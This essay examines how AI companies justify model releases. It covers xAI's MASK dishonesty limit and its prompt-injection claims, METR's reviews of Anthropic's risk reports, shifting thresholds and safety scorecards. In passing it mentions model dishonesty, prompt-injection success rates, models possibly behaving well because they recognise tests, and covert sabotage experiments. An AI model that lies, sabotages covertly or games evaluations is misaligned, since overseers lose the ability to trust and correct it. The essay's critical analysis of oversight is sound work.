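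MASK is somewhat relevant to control, because developers partly rely on a model's own account of what it is doing, and a model that lies readily is harder to supervise. A high score is therefore a reason to worry, but a low score is very weak evidence that a model is safe. xAI used the MASK score as its only numeric limit for loss of control.

### How xAI treated its own limit

Six days after publishing the framework, xAI exceeded the limit. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new programming model, which xAI released anyway. The company explained that the model was meant for coding and that it didn't expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

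xAI deserves some credit for publishing that reason beside a bad score, but it isn't a strong one. The framework's limit has no exception for programming models, which often act on a computer with little supervision. Another clause lets xAI release a model whose benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, but xAI didn't make that argument, and the card doesn't mention the limit.

Another claim in the same card fails the third step. xAI wrote that it observed "robustness to prompt injections", which are attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions, but the attack succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. The increase is easy to miss because xAI printed Grok 4's result as 0.02 and the later one as 26.9.

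ailabwatch had received no reply from xAI when the criticism appeared on the blog. The company's later documents are the nearest thing to an answer. In its revision of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) kept both limits and claimed that the framework complied with SB 53. By April 2026, in the card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) was using a modified version of MASK, which makes it harder to compare scores with the old limit. Then, in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped both limits. It now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, based on "all the available evidence". It refers to risk tiers but doesn't define them.

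Outsiders could check xAI's old MASK limit, which is how they knew that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it, but they can't check the new standard at all. xAI understandably abandoned the limit, which critics had called nearly meaningless, and a company that weighs many tests may well make better decisions than one that relies on a single poor test. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework, so a critic can ask xAI for its justification for dropping both limits.

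xAI still reports MASK results. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), a list of changes shows that it corrected them five days after the card's original date. Announcing the correction is an improvement on the unannounced edit of 2025.

### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has one section that weighs risks against benefits and another that looks back at the company's deployment decisions. Its argument about automated research is useful to compare with xAI's card. Anthropic feared that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous science, including the development of more powerful AI. It concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way was very low.

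| Step | xAI on Grok 4 | Anthropic on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | None stated | A section on risks and benefits, and a review of past decisions |
| Standard | Two limits, in another document | Whether the model could fully automate research in important fields, or was very close to it |
| Main test | MASK | A survey of 16 employees |
| Result that would change the conclusion | A score of 1 in 2 or more | Any loss of confidence that the model falls short, which would require a fuller risk report |
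| Important gap | The misuse result that the framework calls for | An argument that AI research gives early warning of automation in biology and other fields |
| Outside check | An unnamed tester, on hacking only | METR, with access to unpublished material |

Anthropic's reasoning is much easier to follow, which also makes it much easier to attack. The fourth step exposes one weakness. In this argument, Anthropic promised to write a more thorough report if it became less confident, but not to withhold the model.

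METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also identifies a weakness in Anthropic's staff survey, which asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 40% and at 1% would have chosen the same answer, although only the 1% estimate supports the conclusion that the risk is very low.

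Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) called this a miscount, because Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a "no", and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. A model that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction wouldn't have automated research completely, but it could still speed up AI development enormously.

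### What outside reviewers add

Anthropic's readers could have spotted the small sample themselves, but they couldn't have known how the company worded the survey or what happened in the follow-up conversations. METR learned about both because Anthropic had shared the survey questions and summaries of the conversations with it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Its own tests persuaded it, as did the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. That is good evidence about the model, but Anthropic didn't have those months of experience when it released Opus 4.6. A release can turn out to have been safe even though the company's reasons for it were inadequate.

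In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its main objections were that Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, and had given little evidence of the upper limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic also told METR privately that some of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at covert sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about errors elsewhere in the report.

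Reviewers who can read the redacted text can also judge whether the company was right to withhold it, which readers would otherwise have to take on trust. METR examined all five redactions in the public version of the sabotage report. It thought that revealing them would add little to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

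Anthropic has had considerable power over its reviewers. It chose METR and was already sharing unpublished drafts with it at the time of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review itself, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that it didn't for the August 2026 report. METR takes no payment for its work and is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

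For the August report, METR published two reviews of different sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". The later review, on automated research, drew on much more internal data. The terms changed over the year:

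| METR's work | What it saw | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | An unpublished supplement, the survey questions and answers to follow-up questions | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Automated research, 5 November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact, but METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on the missing material |
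| Embedded team, announced 15 October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | No prior approval, and redactions only in limited areas |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the embedded team has six members and that Anthropic may redact information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite.

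METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contains the most serious disagreement so far. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in response to the group's November findings on acceleration that Anthropic now seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall.

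Anthropic's heavy redactions make its document hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, includes a table of the important evidence the evaluators could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would help competitors and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker one to withhold whether the company had crossed its own threshold, and METR was able to publish its view on that.

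### When the standard changes

A company can also pass its own test by changing the test. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its models don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, because Anthropic also wrote that they may give people trying to make these weapons significant uplift.

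Anthropic could argue that "significantly help" was too vague, and that a threshold is more useful if it separates helpful models from ones that can replace an expert. Both points are reasonable, but they would have been more convincing if the company had made them before its models came close to the old threshold. Critics can catch a change like this by checking whether the new model would have passed under the framework that applied to the previous one. If it wouldn't have, the company's reasons for changing the framework are part of its justification for the release.

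Companies have also weakened what they promise to do if a model fails. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic did so when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

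The usual argument for such a condition is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take its place. But only Anthropic has the information to judge how far ahead its unreleased models are. Critics can ask it to state, with each major release, whether it thought it had a significant lead and, if not, what it would have done with one.

A company can also change what a framework means without changing its text, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. The best protection is a dated note of how the company explained a clause when it first published it.

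### Grades and scorecards

Systematic assessments help critics decide which documents to read closely. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the US scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table shows the overall results and those for the three areas most closely related to written justifications.

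| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
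| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies all scored better on sharing information than on assessing risk, so a company that publishes a lot may not have assessed risk well.

Companies can fairly object to the index on several grounds. The institute campaigns for limits on AI development and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it isn't a neutral examiner. The grades are experts' judgements, and a company with more staff to write reports may earn a better grade than an equally careful one that publishes less. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The index still has some use, but an overall grade doesn't prove that a release was reckless.

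Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they disclose facts about a model, such as its training data. It can show which facts a company has withheld, but a company can earn points without explaining any decision.

Critics can judge a document by whether its evidence supports its conclusions. AI Lab Watch did this in a 2025 review of evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and argued that the results mostly didn't support the companies' conclusions about dangerous capabilities. A reviewer who works this way has to read each argument and may misjudge it, but a company can answer a specific objection more easily than a low letter grade, because it can point to a test, a limit or a missing step.
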